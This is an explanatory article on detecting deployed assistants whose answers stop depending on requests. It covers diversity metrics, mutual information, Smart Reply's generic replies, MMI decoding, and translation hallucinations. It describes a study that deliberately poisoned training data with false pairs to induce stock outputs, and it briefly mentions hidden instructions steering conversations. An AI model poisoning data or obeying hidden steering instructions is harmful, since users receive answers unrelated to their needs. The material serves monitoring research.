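# Near-identical outputs across different inputs as a sign of a failing deployed assistant

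## How to tell whether answers depend on requests

Input dependence is how much you can infer about a request from the answer to it. A public AI assistant should have high input dependence, because people bring it different problems. It can lose this if training pushes the underlying language model towards a handful of safe replies, a software fault drops the customer's message before it reaches the model, or a hidden instruction steers every conversation to one topic. The answers often stay fluent and polite, which makes the failure hard to notice.

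Suppose an online shop has charged one customer twice for a kettle, and another customer's parcel is missing even though the tracking page reads "delivered". Both write to the shop, and its assistant sends them the same reply: "Thanks for getting in touch. We're sorry about the trouble with your order and we're looking into it." Each customer sees a slightly vague answer with nothing false in it. They would have to compare replies to discover that they were the same, which a shop's customers don't do. The operator can compare them because both conversations are in one log.

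Sameness is appealing as a warning sign because an operator can look for it without knowing the right answer to either complaint. Measuring it efficiently over a large volume of traffic, and trusting the result, is harder. Whether an operator can do both depends on which kind of sameness they measure.

### One request many times, or many requests once

Put the same question to an assistant sixteen times, and the variety among the answers is its *per-input diversity*. Put many different questions to it, keep one answer from each, and the variety among those is its *cross-input diversity*. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, wrote both down as formulas. Let D be any measure that takes a set of texts and returns a score for how varied they are. Take N requests, collect K answers to each, and write O₁ for the set of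 answers to request 1, O₂ for the answers to request 2, and so on. Then:

Per-input diversity = (1/N) × [D(O₁) + D(O₂) + … + D(O_N)]

Cross-input diversity = D({first answer in O₁, first answer in O₂, …, first answer in O_N})

Kirk and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 500 requests. They found that preference tuning (training a model towards answers that people rate higher) reduced the variety among answers to the same request more than the variety between answers to different requests.

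Low per-input diversity is a nuisance in an assistant that writes stories, where it usually accompanies *mode collapse*, a model's concentration on a few of the many kinds of output it could give. In a shop's assistant it may be desirable, since a customer who asks twice about the returns period should get the same answer both times. The example of the kettle and the missing parcel concerns cross-input diversity. This is also easier to measure, because a log already contains one answer to each of many requests, whereas measuring per-input diversity requires running every sampled request repeatedly.

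Neither formula, though, keeps track of which answer went to which request. That turns out to be a serious omission.

### The arithmetic of dependence

Information theory has a unit for this. The *entropy* of something uncertain, written H, is the average number of bits (yes-or-no answers) it takes to pin down how it turned out. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions settle the matter. Call the request X and the output Z. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of AI agents whose reasoning had lost touch with their tasks, start from a standard identity:

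H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

The left side is the variety of all the outputs pooled together. On the right, I(X;Z) is the *mutual information* between request and output, which measures input dependence, and H(Z|X) is the variety left once you know the request. So some of the pooled variety comes from differences between requests, and the rest would be there even if everyone asked the same thing.

A toy example shows why the split matters. Two assistants receive four equally common requests and have four possible replies. Assistant A ignores the request and picks a reply at random. Assistant B has one fixed reply for each request.

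| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled variety, H(Z) | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Variety left once the request is known | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Input dependence, I(X;Z) | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of guessing the request from the reply | 1 in 4 | certain |

A and B look the same in the pooled log. Each reply appears in a quarter of the conversations, so any score computed from the replies alone will be the same for both, even though A is useless and B may be perfect. An operator who thought variety was healthy and checked only how much the replies to each input varied would even prefer A.

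Wang and colleagues call A's condition *template collapse*, meaning that outputs vary for any one input but are interchangeable between inputs. The last row of the table is a small *matching test*, in which a person or program tries to pick out which of P requests produced a given answer. Blind guessing succeeds 1 time in P, so with 64 requests an assistant that ignores its input scores about 1.6%. The test can separate A from B because it uses the pairing of request and reply.

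If D were entropy, the cross-input formula would give H(Z) and the per-input formula would give H(Z|X). The identity implies that subtracting the second from the first would then give the input dependence exactly. The practical scores described below are not entropies, so the same subtraction gives only suggestive evidence of input dependence.

### Two ceilings

Two limits follow from the identity, and between them they govern what sameness can prove.

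Leftover variety cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) can never exceed H(Z). Near-identical outputs therefore prove low dependence. For example, if an assistant gives one stock reply in 99% of conversations and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over ten others, its pooled entropy is about 0.11 bits, and its input dependence can be no higher than that. Telling apart a thousand equally common problems would take about 10 bits. Varied outputs, however, do not establish that replies depend on requests. Assistant A's replies have 2 bits of variety and no input dependence.

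Entropy treats two replies that differ by one character as two different replies. A thousand messages that read "Your refund of £14.20 is on its way", each with a different amount, therefore have high entropy even though they look like copies. The amounts also carry real information. To use the ceiling, an operator has to group *near-duplicates* first (outputs whose wording or meaning differs by less than a set threshold) and compute the entropy of the groups. The ceiling then applies to what the group reveals about the request and excludes any information in the amount.

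Mutual information is symmetrical, so I(X;Z) also can't exceed H(X), the variety of the requests. If the shop's website goes down and 90% of the day's messages ask about that, with ten other questions sharing the rest equally, the requests carry only about 0.8 bits. A flawless assistant would give the same answer nine times out of ten. Identical answers are *legitimate sameness* when they are correct because the requests call for the same answer. H(X) should therefore measure the variety in what people need rather than in how they word it, since customers can ask whether the site is down in many different ways.

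People also vary their replies less when the situation calls for it. *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) had five people reply in writing to each short conversation. On an embedding-based diversity measure, replies to apologies scored 0.65 and replies to thanks 0.66, compared with 0.74 for replies to yes-or-no questions and 0.73 for replies to "wh" questions (who, what, why). The differences were in the predicted direction, though few in the writing task were statistically significant.

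So a low diversity score on its own doesn't amount to a fault. It has to be low *for those requests*.

### What the common measures count

Nobody can compute H(Z) directly for real assistant traffic, because almost all replies longer than a few words are unique strings. Ten thousand unique strings give the same 13.3 bits whether they are ten thousand good answers or one apology reworded ten thousand times. Evaluators therefore use substitute measures, which fall roughly into those that compare wording and those that approximate meaning.

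The crudest measure is the share of exact duplicates. It takes very little compute and is hard to dispute, but it misses responses that differ by even one comma. It still finds more repetition than one might expect. *PLDiv* (2026) examined sets of ten model responses and found at least one exact repeat in 118 of 203 sets of story endings.

*Distinct n-grams* come next. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. The trouble is length. Ten thousand replies of fifty words make half a million words, and even a rich vocabulary of 30,000 would give a single-word score of at most 0.06. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out that psychologists had met this problem decades earlier, when they used the same ratio on the speech of children with communication disorders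 and saw the score fall simply because a child talked more. Their repair is the *expectation-adjusted distinct* score, or EAD:

EAD = N / ( V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C] )

Here N is the number of different tokens (words or pieces of words), C is the total number of tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different tokens expected from C random draws if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. Dividing by it removes most of the penalty on long text, though Liu and colleagues still saw EAD decline with length on Twitter data. EAD still only counts words, so replacing repeated words with synonyms can raise it.

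*Self-BLEU* applies BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many word sequences two texts share, to pairs of outputs from the same system. High overlap means low diversity. The method is slow on large collections because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, so 50,000 replies make about 1.25 billion pairs. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) gives a running time of 48 to 800 hours for pairwise scores on a collection of that size.

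A *compression ratio* measures much of the same repetition in seconds. It is the size of a file containing all the replies divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a high ratio means low diversity. Length also badly distorts this measure. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, full news articles averaging 452 words had a ratio of 2.62 and GPT-4's 55-word summaries of them 2.36, which made the articles look more repetitive. When every text was cut to the same length, the order reversed, with 2.27 for the articles and 2.29 for GPT-4. gzip also looks for repeats only within the last 32 kilobytes, a few thousand words, so in a big log it may miss identical replies sent an hour apart.

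Outputs can share the same grammar even when they share few words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) label each word with its part of speech and look for sequences of labels that recur across a collection. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but their parts of speech follow the same order. Templates six labels long appeared in 95% of film-review summaries by the models of the time, against 38% of human texts. The figures for summaries of medical evidence were 88% for models and 83% for people, because medical reviews are formulaic whoever writes them. A high template rate in customer service may likewise reflect only house style.

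None of these counts can detect when two differently worded texts mean the same thing. *Are all LLMs the same?* (Kayser-Bril, 2025) gives an example from an attempt to compare lists of historical events, where "First successful atomic bomb used in warfare" and "Enola Gay takes off for Hiroshima" describe the same event but share no words.

The usual remedy is to compare *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts, so that similar texts lie close together. The common score is the average distance between all pairs, or one minus their average cosine similarity. It can be computed in one pass through the log, without comparing every pair. If n embeddings are each scaled to length 1 and their sum has length S, the average similarity over all pairs is (S² − n) / (n(n − 1)).

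But an average over pairs is a poor way to detect a problem that affects only part of the traffic. If 5% of replies collapse into a single text, only about a quarter of 1% of the pairs consist of two collapsed replies, so the average barely changes. The average distance from each reply to its nearest neighbour, or Chamfer distance, would fall by around 5%, because every collapsed reply now has an identical neighbour at distance zero.

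*NLI diversity* measures logical differences between responses. It uses a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or neither. Contradictions raise the score and implications lower it, so it can separate "we will refund you" from "we will not refund you", which share most of their words. It suits comparing several answers to one question. It is less informative across different requests, since a sentence about a kettle and a sentence about a parcel usually neither imply nor contradict each other.

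*The Vendi Score* (2022) describes its measure as the effective number of dissimilar items in a sample. The calculation starts with a table of the similarity between every pair of n replies. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are n numbers that sum to 1 and show how far the table reduces to a few patterns. The score is *e* raised to the entropy of those eigenvalues, measured in natural logarithms. Twenty unrelated replies score 20 and twenty identical ones score 1. If similarity is 1 for identical replies and 0 for all others, the score is exactly 2 to the power H(Z). Assistants A and B both score 4, so the Vendi Score, which is a version of pooled entropy that allows for partial similarity, can't distinguish them either. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a parameter that controls how much weight common items get. The score is most sensitive to duplicates when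 the parameter is infinite, and responds more to rare items when it is low.

### Eight replies, scored

Here are two sets of invented support replies, each sent to four customers with four different problems.

The specific set:

- Your parcel is in Leeds and will arrive on Friday.
- We have refunded the second charge to your card.
- Hold the reset button for ten seconds.
- Yes, you can change the name on the ticket.

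The stock set:

- Thanks for writing, we are looking into it.
- Thank you, our team is checking this now.
- Sorry about that, someone will investigate shortly.
- We appreciate your message and will review it.

To illustrate the Vendi Score, we can assume a similarity of 0.9 between any two stock replies and 0.1 between any two specific replies. In practice, an embedding model would compute these similarities.

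| | Specific set | Stock set |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 0 | 0 |
| Different words / total words | 30/35 = 0.86 | 28/31 = 0.90 |
| Different word pairs / total word pairs | 31/31 = 1.00 | 27/27 = 1.00 |
| Vendi Score | 3.9 | 1.4 |

Counting duplicates or distinct word pairs doesn't separate the two sets. Counting distinct single words ranks the stock replies as more varied than the helpful ones, mainly because the helpful ones keep using "the". EAD would not change this, because 35 words is a tiny fraction of a vocabulary of 30,000. Only the meaning-based score correctly ranks the helpful replies as more varied.

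Suppose the replies in the specific set are shuffled so that all four customers get somebody else's answer. The customer with the double charge gets the reply about Leeds, and the one with the lost parcel gets instructions for holding down a reset button. Every number in the table stays the same. These measures take only the replies as input, so no improvement to the embedding model or the formula can detect the shuffle. To detect it, an operator has to check the replies against the requests.

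### How well the scores agree with people

A diversity score should track what a reader would call diverse. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) introduced the test that most later work relies on. Crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making them as different in content as they could. They then picked one of those responses and rephrased it five times. A good measure of content diversity should score the first set high and the second low. In a separate test, the researchers had models write the responses and varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next word. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

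| | Content: story endings | Content: dialogue replies | Content: sentence completions | Temperature (range over the three tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.76–0.91 |
| Sentence-embedding distance | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.65–0.80 |
| Human raters | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.69–0.81 |

Counts of different words track temperature better than human judges do, but they track differences in content much worse. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of what a model writes. In one of their examples, two sets of responses answer someone who asks what they missed in the first twenty minutes. The first set has five different responses, and the second has five ways of saying "not much". The share of different words is 0.88 in the first set and 0.80 in the second, a gap too small to base an alarm on.

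This work only partly supports the claim Kirk and colleagues cite it for, that all three of their measures (EAD, embedding distance and NLI diversity) align well with human judgement. It did not test NLI diversity, and n-gram scores did poorly on content. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) later tested two versions of the NLI score and found correlations of 0.63 and 0.64 with human ratings on the content sets.

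Newer comparisons mostly give the same ranking. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports overall correlations with human labels of 0.80 for embedding diversity, 0.64 for vocabulary diversity and 0.26 for compression. The embedding figure ranged from 0.43 to 0.82 depending on the type of task, so a score that works on one kind of traffic may not work on another. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) feed the responses one after another to a language model and measure how surprising the last one still is, weighted by how plausible the responses are individually. On the part of Tevet and Berant's data where it did best, this method sorted varied sets from rephrased ones with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for sentence embeddings. Khoriaty and colleagues also found a flaw in the benchmark. Its rephrased sets are built on specific,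 dramatic endings, which are harder for a model to predict in the first place than the typical response in a varied set.

The other popular shortcut is to have a language model judge diversity. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports that such a judge's scores correlated highly with human ratings over 18 prompts. But the 18 pairs of scores it lists give a correlation of about 0.4, which most people would call moderate at best.

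A model's outputs can also become more varied in wording while becoming more alike in meaning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed a family of open models through stages of training. On creative writing, EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding diversity, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A dashboard based only on word counts would have shown a large improvement even though the stories were becoming more similar.

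The choice of embedding score also matters. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 scores on data whose diversity they controlled, checking whether each score ranked five collections correctly by diversity. They advise against average pairwise distance, the most widely used score. Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a network and summarises its structure, did best on single Wikipedia sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, followed by Chamfer distance at 0.82 and the Vendi Score at 0.77. Su and colleagues leave open whether this ranking holds for longer texts, which assistants typically write.

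Human ratings of diversity have problems too. Raters give badly written sets lower diversity scores, so Tevet and Berant had them rate quality first and then told them to disregard it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that the same confusion may explain a mismatch between its automatic and human scores. People also disagree about what counts as the same. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), annotators with engineering backgrounds judged whether two correct solutions to a maths problem used the same approach, and they agreed on 80% of the pairs. A diversity score also can't stand in for a quality score. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi compared seven automatic measures with human ratings of 200 short stories in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), and most of the correlations fell between −0.2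 and 0.2.

A larger gap for monitoring live traffic is that nearly all of this evidence comes from sets of responses to a *single* prompt, which validates the measures only for per-input diversity. Liu and colleagues come closest to testing diversity across inputs. Their raters scored sets of fifteen replies, drawn from across many queries, for ten dialogue systems. Ten systems is a small sample for a correlation, but EAD's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.62 on one dataset and 0.65 on the other, against 0.42 and 0.62 for the unadjusted score.

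*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a critique of claims that language models all sound alike, says that no measure of similarity in meaning has been validated at the scale or on the kind of prompts for which people now make such claims. It proposes collecting human similarity judgements on matched sets of responses to real users' prompts, then using those judgements instead of convention to set the threshold for "the same". *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports similar work on a small scale. Annotators rated pairs of responses for overall similarity and then separately for meaning and for form, and the comparison with human ratings covers 90 pairs.

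## Gmail's Smart Reply and its habit of answering "I love you"

In November 2015 Google launched Smart Reply in Inbox, an email app for Gmail users. The feature suggested up to three short answers to an email, and the user could send one with a couple of taps. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) reports that an early prototype tended to suggest "I love you" in reply to "seemingly anything". Miklós's launch announcement of the same title (2015) adds that the suggestion was common when Google tested the feature on its own staff. Neither post says how often it appeared, so nobody outside Google can tell how close the prototype came to ignoring its input.

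### Why a common reply is a safe bet

The prototype was a *sequence-to-sequence* model. One neural network reads the incoming email word by word and turns it into a list of numbers, and a second network writes a reply from those numbers. Google trained both networks on real emails and the replies people had sent, so that they would produce likely replies. "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are all very common replies. When the model could extract little information from an email, its best guess was a common reply.

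*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach et al., 2016), the paper on the production system, reports how often the reply a person actually sent was among the ten that a method ranked highest. Ranking replies at random succeeded about 0.06% of the time, and the trained model succeeded 48.3% of the time. Ranking replies only by how common they were, without looking at the email, succeeded 32.1% of the time, which is two-thirds of the model's score.

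In an even clearer case from testing, the algorithm identified "Sent from my iPhone" as a popular response, according to 9to5Google, which quotes *The Wall Street Journal*. The phrase appears at the bottom of replies to every kind of email, so it is very likely whatever the sender asked. Engineers fixed the problem before any user saw it.

The prototype would also suggest "How about tomorrow?", "Wanna get together tomorrow?" and "I suggest we meet tomorrow." as its three most likely replies to a single email. All three may fit the email, but they give the user no real choice. Google needed one fix for this problem, called low per-input diversity, and another for the low cross-input diversity of replying "I love you" to everything.

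### Dividing by the prior

For "I love you", Google divided the likelihood of each candidate reply by some measure of its *prior probability*, which is how likely the reply is before anyone looks at the email. Suppose a colleague writes, "Could you send me Tuesday's slides?" With invented numbers, two candidates might compare like this:

| Candidate reply | Likelihood given this email | Prior probability | Likelihood / prior |
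|---|---|---|---|
| I love you | 2% | 2.5% | 0.8 |
| I'll send them tonight | 0.5% | 0.01% | 50 |

As a reply to the request for slides, "I love you" is four times as likely as "I'll send them tonight." Dividing each reply's likelihood by its usual likelihood puts "I love you" far behind, because the request made it slightly less likely than usual and made "I'll send them tonight" fifty times more likely.

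Bayes' theorem gives another way to read the last column:

p(reply | email) / p(reply) = p(email | reply) / p(email)

The denominator on the right-hand side is the same for every candidate, so ranking replies by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by how probable they make the email. The division therefore favours replies that would do well in a matching test.

### Chatbots that said "I don't know"

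Research chatbots had the same problem. *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015) introduced a chatbot, trained by the *sequence-to-sequence* method, that Google's researchers found fun to talk to. But the paper acknowledged that people talk mostly to exchange information, not to predict the next step. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015), posted a few weeks before Smart Reply launched, examined the dull replies that resulted. When asked its name, one of the paper's chatbots ranked "I don't know" above "My name is Robert". Specific answers split the probability among Robert, John and every other name, while "I don't know" gets some probability whatever the question is. "I don't know" appeared in only 0.45% of the training sentences, yet four stock replies made up 32% of those the researchers generated.

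Their remedy was to choose the reply T to a message S that maximises

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

λ sets how heavily to penalise common replies. At λ = 0 the method simply picks the most likely reply, and at λ = 1 it divides by the full prior. With λ = 1, the average score over all pairs of messages and replies is the mutual information between them, so Li and colleagues called the method *maximum mutual information*, or MMI. A small penalty can be enough to help. In the slides example, any λ above about 0.25 puts "I'll send them tonight" first.

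Too large a penalty promotes nonsensical replies. For example, a third candidate, "Slides them tonight I'll", might have a likelihood of 0.01% given the email and a prior of 0.00005%. Hardly anyone would write it, but anyone who did would probably be writing about slides. Its ratio of likelihood to prior is 200, so it ranks above the other two at λ = 1. The sensible reply ranks first only when λ is between about 0.25 and 0.74.

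Li and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. A fluent sentence has a high prior for much the same reason as a dull one, so the penalty hits both and can produce ungrammatical replies. One of their answers was to penalise only the first few words. The other was to use Bayes' theorem to rewrite the score as

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

Here a second model, trained in reverse, estimates how likely the message is given the reply. The two formulas rank replies identically if the probabilities are exact, but learned models only approximate them, so the rankings differ. The reverse model can only score complete replies, so the system has to write a list of candidates first and then re-rank them. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) notes the extra training time this takes and the need for a varied list. Re-ranking can't do much if every candidate is a version of "I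 don't know".

Li and colleagues tested both versions on Twitter conversations and film subtitles. BLEU here measures how closely the chatbot's reply matches a human reply to the same message.

| | Twitter: BLEU | Twitter: different words / total words | Subtitles: BLEU | Subtitles: different words / total words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 4.31 | 0.023 | 1.28 | 0.0056 |
| MMI, penalty on common openings | 4.86 | 0.033 | 1.74 | 0.0184 |
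| MMI, reverse model | 5.22 | 0.051 | 1.44 | 0.0103 |

The gains in vocabulary are more striking but weaker evidence, because a count of different words can't detect shuffled replies. BLEU, which can, rose by 21% on Twitter with the reverse model and by 36% on subtitles with the penalty. Both gains were from a very low base, though, and BLEU is a poor measure of conversation because two good replies may share no words. Li and colleagues also report that MMI did better in human evaluations.

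*Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same subtraction to each word, comparing how likely the word is given the full text with how likely it is when the model can't use the most recent part.

### The system Google shipped

Kannan and colleagues call the production version of the prior correction "light normalization". For the email "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", they list the ten best replies before and after it. "Sure, I'll be there" moves from eighth place to first, and the generic "Yes!" drops out. But all ten replies on the new list accept the invitation, while the old list included "What time?". The correction made the replies more specific to the email without making them more different from each other.

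A separate diversity step kept the suggestions from repeating the same intent. Google first built a fixed set of acceptable replies from frequent, anonymised sentences. It grouped them by intent, starting from about a hundred hand-defined groups, including "I love you", with a few examples each. An algorithm spread these labels to similar sentences and found new groups, and human raters checked the results. For each email, the system went down the ranked list and skipped any reply whose intent it had already covered. If the suggestions included a yes but not a no, it ran a second search for a no. For the meeting invitation, it suggested "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow."

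When Google switched the diversity step off, clicks on suggestions fell by about 7.5%. By then, Smart Reply was helping with 10% of all replies sent from Inbox on mobile phones. That share had grown to about 12% by May 2017, according to Strope and Kurzweil (2017) in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*.

The usage figures also show why counting duplicates would not have worked as an alarm. The system processed hundreds of millions of messages a day and offered suggestions for about 11% of them, but it produced only 12,900 different suggestions a day, in 376 groups. Even at 100 million messages a day, three suggestions for each eligible email would come to 33 million, so the average suggestion would have appeared roughly 2,500 times a day. Most of this repetition was presumably legitimate, since "Yes, I can" is a suitable reply to many emails.

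### A model that was too specific

Google's next version had the opposite fault. In *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017) replaced the word-by-word model with a faster one that scored how well a reply fit an email. It was trained to pick the real reply to an email from a batch that included replies to other emails. Common replies appeared more often as wrong answers, so the model learned to give them lower scores. If it learned this task perfectly, its score would amount to log p(T|S) − log p(T), which is the MMI formula with λ = 1.

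The new system suggested replies that were too specific and often too long. For the message "Did you manage to print the document?", it suggested "It's printed", "I have printed it" and "Yes, all done". In a live experiment, users clicked on its suggestions 67% as often as on the old system's. Henderson and colleagues then added a bonus for common replies, α log p(T), which in effect lowers λ to 1 − α. The suggestions became "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't", and clicks rose to 88% of the old rate. Better training data and a changed network structure later raised clicks to 104% of the old rate.

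So Google had to penalise common replies in one system and reward them in the next. User studies for the first system had found that people wanted suggestions highly specific to the email, but clicks on the second show that this preference has a limit. Click rate is an imperfect measure of quality, since people may send a bland reply because it is easy. Still, it would be a mistake for an operator to maximise input dependence.

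### Debugging mail that nobody could read

Google's engineers couldn't open users' emails to see what had gone wrong. Kannan and colleagues say they could inspect only aggregate statistics on anonymised sentences that occurred across many users, which made it harder to check quality and debug. They had to work from click rates, counts of suggestions, and tests of whether the model could predict the replies people had sent.

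Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, tried to automate more of this. They trained a second network to read an email and a reply and classify the reply as written by a person or by Smart Reply's model. It was right 62.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On a hundred donated emails, it assigned low scores to the model's most common replies, such as "Thank you!" and "Yes!", which suggests that it had learned to detect the overuse of stock phrases without explicit instruction. It also assigned high scores to long replies that made no sense. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that people would prefer a chatbot whose replies the network mistook for human ones. Their method also requires many human replies to similar messages. Gmail had plenty, but a shop that has always used an automated assistant may not.

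The public accounts suggest that people spotted the "I love you" problem first. Miklós credits feedback from Google's staff for the fix, while Google Research credits an analysis of the model and a correction for each reply's prior probability. Both accounts can be true if staff complained and engineers then worked out why. Staff were well placed to notice because each saw suggestions for many different emails.

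The model also lacked information it needed. *Who Wrote this?* (2022) quotes a press account that attributes "I love you" to the model not having information about how the sender and recipient were related, so it offered the same replies to a boss and a long-lost sibling. Some emails contained clues to the relationship, such as "Dear Mum", but the production system deleted greetings and sign-offs and replaced personal names with placeholders before passing the text to the model. Dividing by the prior can't restore those details. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, the current version, Suggested Replies, uses the conversation's context and matches the user's writing style.

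## Translation systems that gave one sentence for many sources

Machine translation is a stricter test than email replies of whether a system's output still depends on its input, because "Yes, I can" suits many emails but correctly translates very few sentences. If two unrelated sentences are given the same English translation, at least one of the translations is almost certainly wrong, and anyone who reads both languages can tell which.

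Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, studied the worst of these errors, called *hallucinations*. In an *oscillatory hallucination*, the system keeps repeating a phrase. A *detached hallucination* is fluent but unrelated to the source text. For example, one German source was about something that only more rigorous controls could detect. The English output began "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and went on to call fighting a privilege, and someone who read only the English might well have blamed the German author for these claims.

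### Damaging the training data on purpose

Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences, a source and its translation (the target). Developers often collect these pairs by automatically matching texts from the web, which produces some false pairs. Raunak and colleagues suspected that different patterns of false pairs cause different hallucinations.

To test this, the researchers trained five German-to-English models on the same 160,000 pairs from transcripts of talks. One model was trained on only those pairs. Each of the other four also got about 21,000 false pairs, roughly 12% of its training data, built in one of four patterns from a larger collection of news, parliamentary and web text. They then gave every model 21 German sentences from the larger collection and checked the translations by hand. BLEU, which measures word overlap, runs from 0 to 100 here.

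| False pairs added | BLEU, ordinary test | BLEU, the 21 sentences | Exact copies of a training target, of 21 | Repetitive loops, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | 20.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Random: every source has its own wrong target | 33.75 | 12.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Many-to-one: 21,000 sources share 21 wrong targets | 33.26 | 12.82 | 8 | 1 |
| One-to-many: 21 sources have 1,000 wrong targets each | 34.03 | 0.55 | 0 | 16 |
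| Fixed: 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | 33.89 | 0.39 | 21 | – |

The last two models did so badly on the 21 sentences because they had been trained on those sentences with wrong translations. The many-to-one model had not been trained on any of them, but for eight it output a word-for-word copy of an English sentence from its training data. For a German sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future, it output "The football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this."

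The effect was weaker in the other direction. When Raunak and colleagues repeated the experiment from English to German, the many-to-one model copied a training target for only two of the 21 sentences.

### Why the same sentence keeps coming back

In the many-to-one data, each of 21 English sentences is paired with 1,000 unrelated German sentences as their supposed translation. Nothing in a German sentence helps predict which of the 21 it is paired with. A model can learn at most that text of this general kind goes with one of the 21 English sentences, each with a probability of about 4.8%.

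That is enough to make the stock sentence more probable than a real translation. Once the model has written the first few words of a stock sentence, the rest is nearly certain, because that sentence appeared 1,000 times in its training data. In a real translation, every word is less certain. If the translation has twenty words and the model gives each a probability of 80%, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. The stock sentence is then four times as likely, so a system that looks for the most probable output will choose it. Research chatbots tended to answer "I don't know" for much the same reason.

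Raunak and colleagues suggest a related explanation, which they did not test. The part of the network that processes the source has to produce the same internal representation for 1,000 different sentences, so it learns to discard what distinguishes them. By contrast, when the data pairs one source with many translations, the model has no single sentence to learn, and its output tends to repeat in loops.

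### Why the test score barely moved

The many-to-one model lost only 0.39 BLEU points on the ordinary test. The other three damaged models scored slightly higher than the clean one, so nobody would have guessed from the five scores which model had sound training data.

The main reason is that the test sentences came from talks, like the good training pairs, while the false pairs came from other kinds of text. The model had learned to translate talks properly and to output stock sentences for other kinds of text. On the 21 sentences from the affected collection, it scored 12.82 BLEU, compared with 20.59 for the clean model, but this is a very small sample.

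A score for a whole test set also hides rare but severe failures. If 1% of a system's translations became worthless, a BLEU of 33.65 would fall by only about a third of a point. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) point out in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* that hallucinations have little effect on such scores, but that a user who sees one is unlikely to trust the system again.

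### Repeated and mismatched

Developers often train translation systems on the output of other translation systems. In *knowledge distillation*, one model retranslates the training sources and a second model learns from the results. In *back-translation*, a model translates ordinary text in one language to create extra training pairs. Raunak and colleagues wanted to know whether these procedures multiply hallucinations, which meant counting them in far more text than people could read. Their detector needs no correct translations to compare against:

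1. Translate every source sentence.
2. Score how similar each translation is to its source. They used LASER, a model whose embeddings are comparable across languages.
3. Mark the 1% of translations with the lowest similarity.
4. List every translation that the system gave to more than one different source.
5. List every translation that seems to loop, meaning that its most repeated four-word sequence occurs at least two more times than the most repeated one in the source.
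6. Count a translation as a hallucination if it is in the lowest 1% and also on either list.

The table below shows the results for repeated translations. The first three rows cover the 160,000 original pairs, and the rest cover a million English sentences that the damaged models translated into German.

| | Translations shared by several sources | Also in the lowest 1% for similarity |
|---|---|---|
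| Original human translations | 1,900 | 41 |
| Retranslated by the clean model | 2,310 | 120 |
| Retranslated by the many-to-one model | 3,090 | 688 |
| Million sentences, random | 7,592 | 5,009 |
| Million sentences, many-to-one | 176,184 | 7,280 |
| Million sentences, one-to-many | 67 | 2 |
| Million sentences, fixed | 65 | 11 |

Repetition alone would have been a poor sign of failure. The original human translations contained 1,900 repeated targets, most of them presumably legitimate, since "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank", for example, can both become "Thank you very much". The similarity condition removed 98% of these repeated targets.

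Counting only repeats that failed to match their sources also made the damage much easier to see. The many-to-one model's retranslations contained 34% more repeats overall than the clean model's, an increase that might be overlooked, but mismatched repeats were nearly six times as common.

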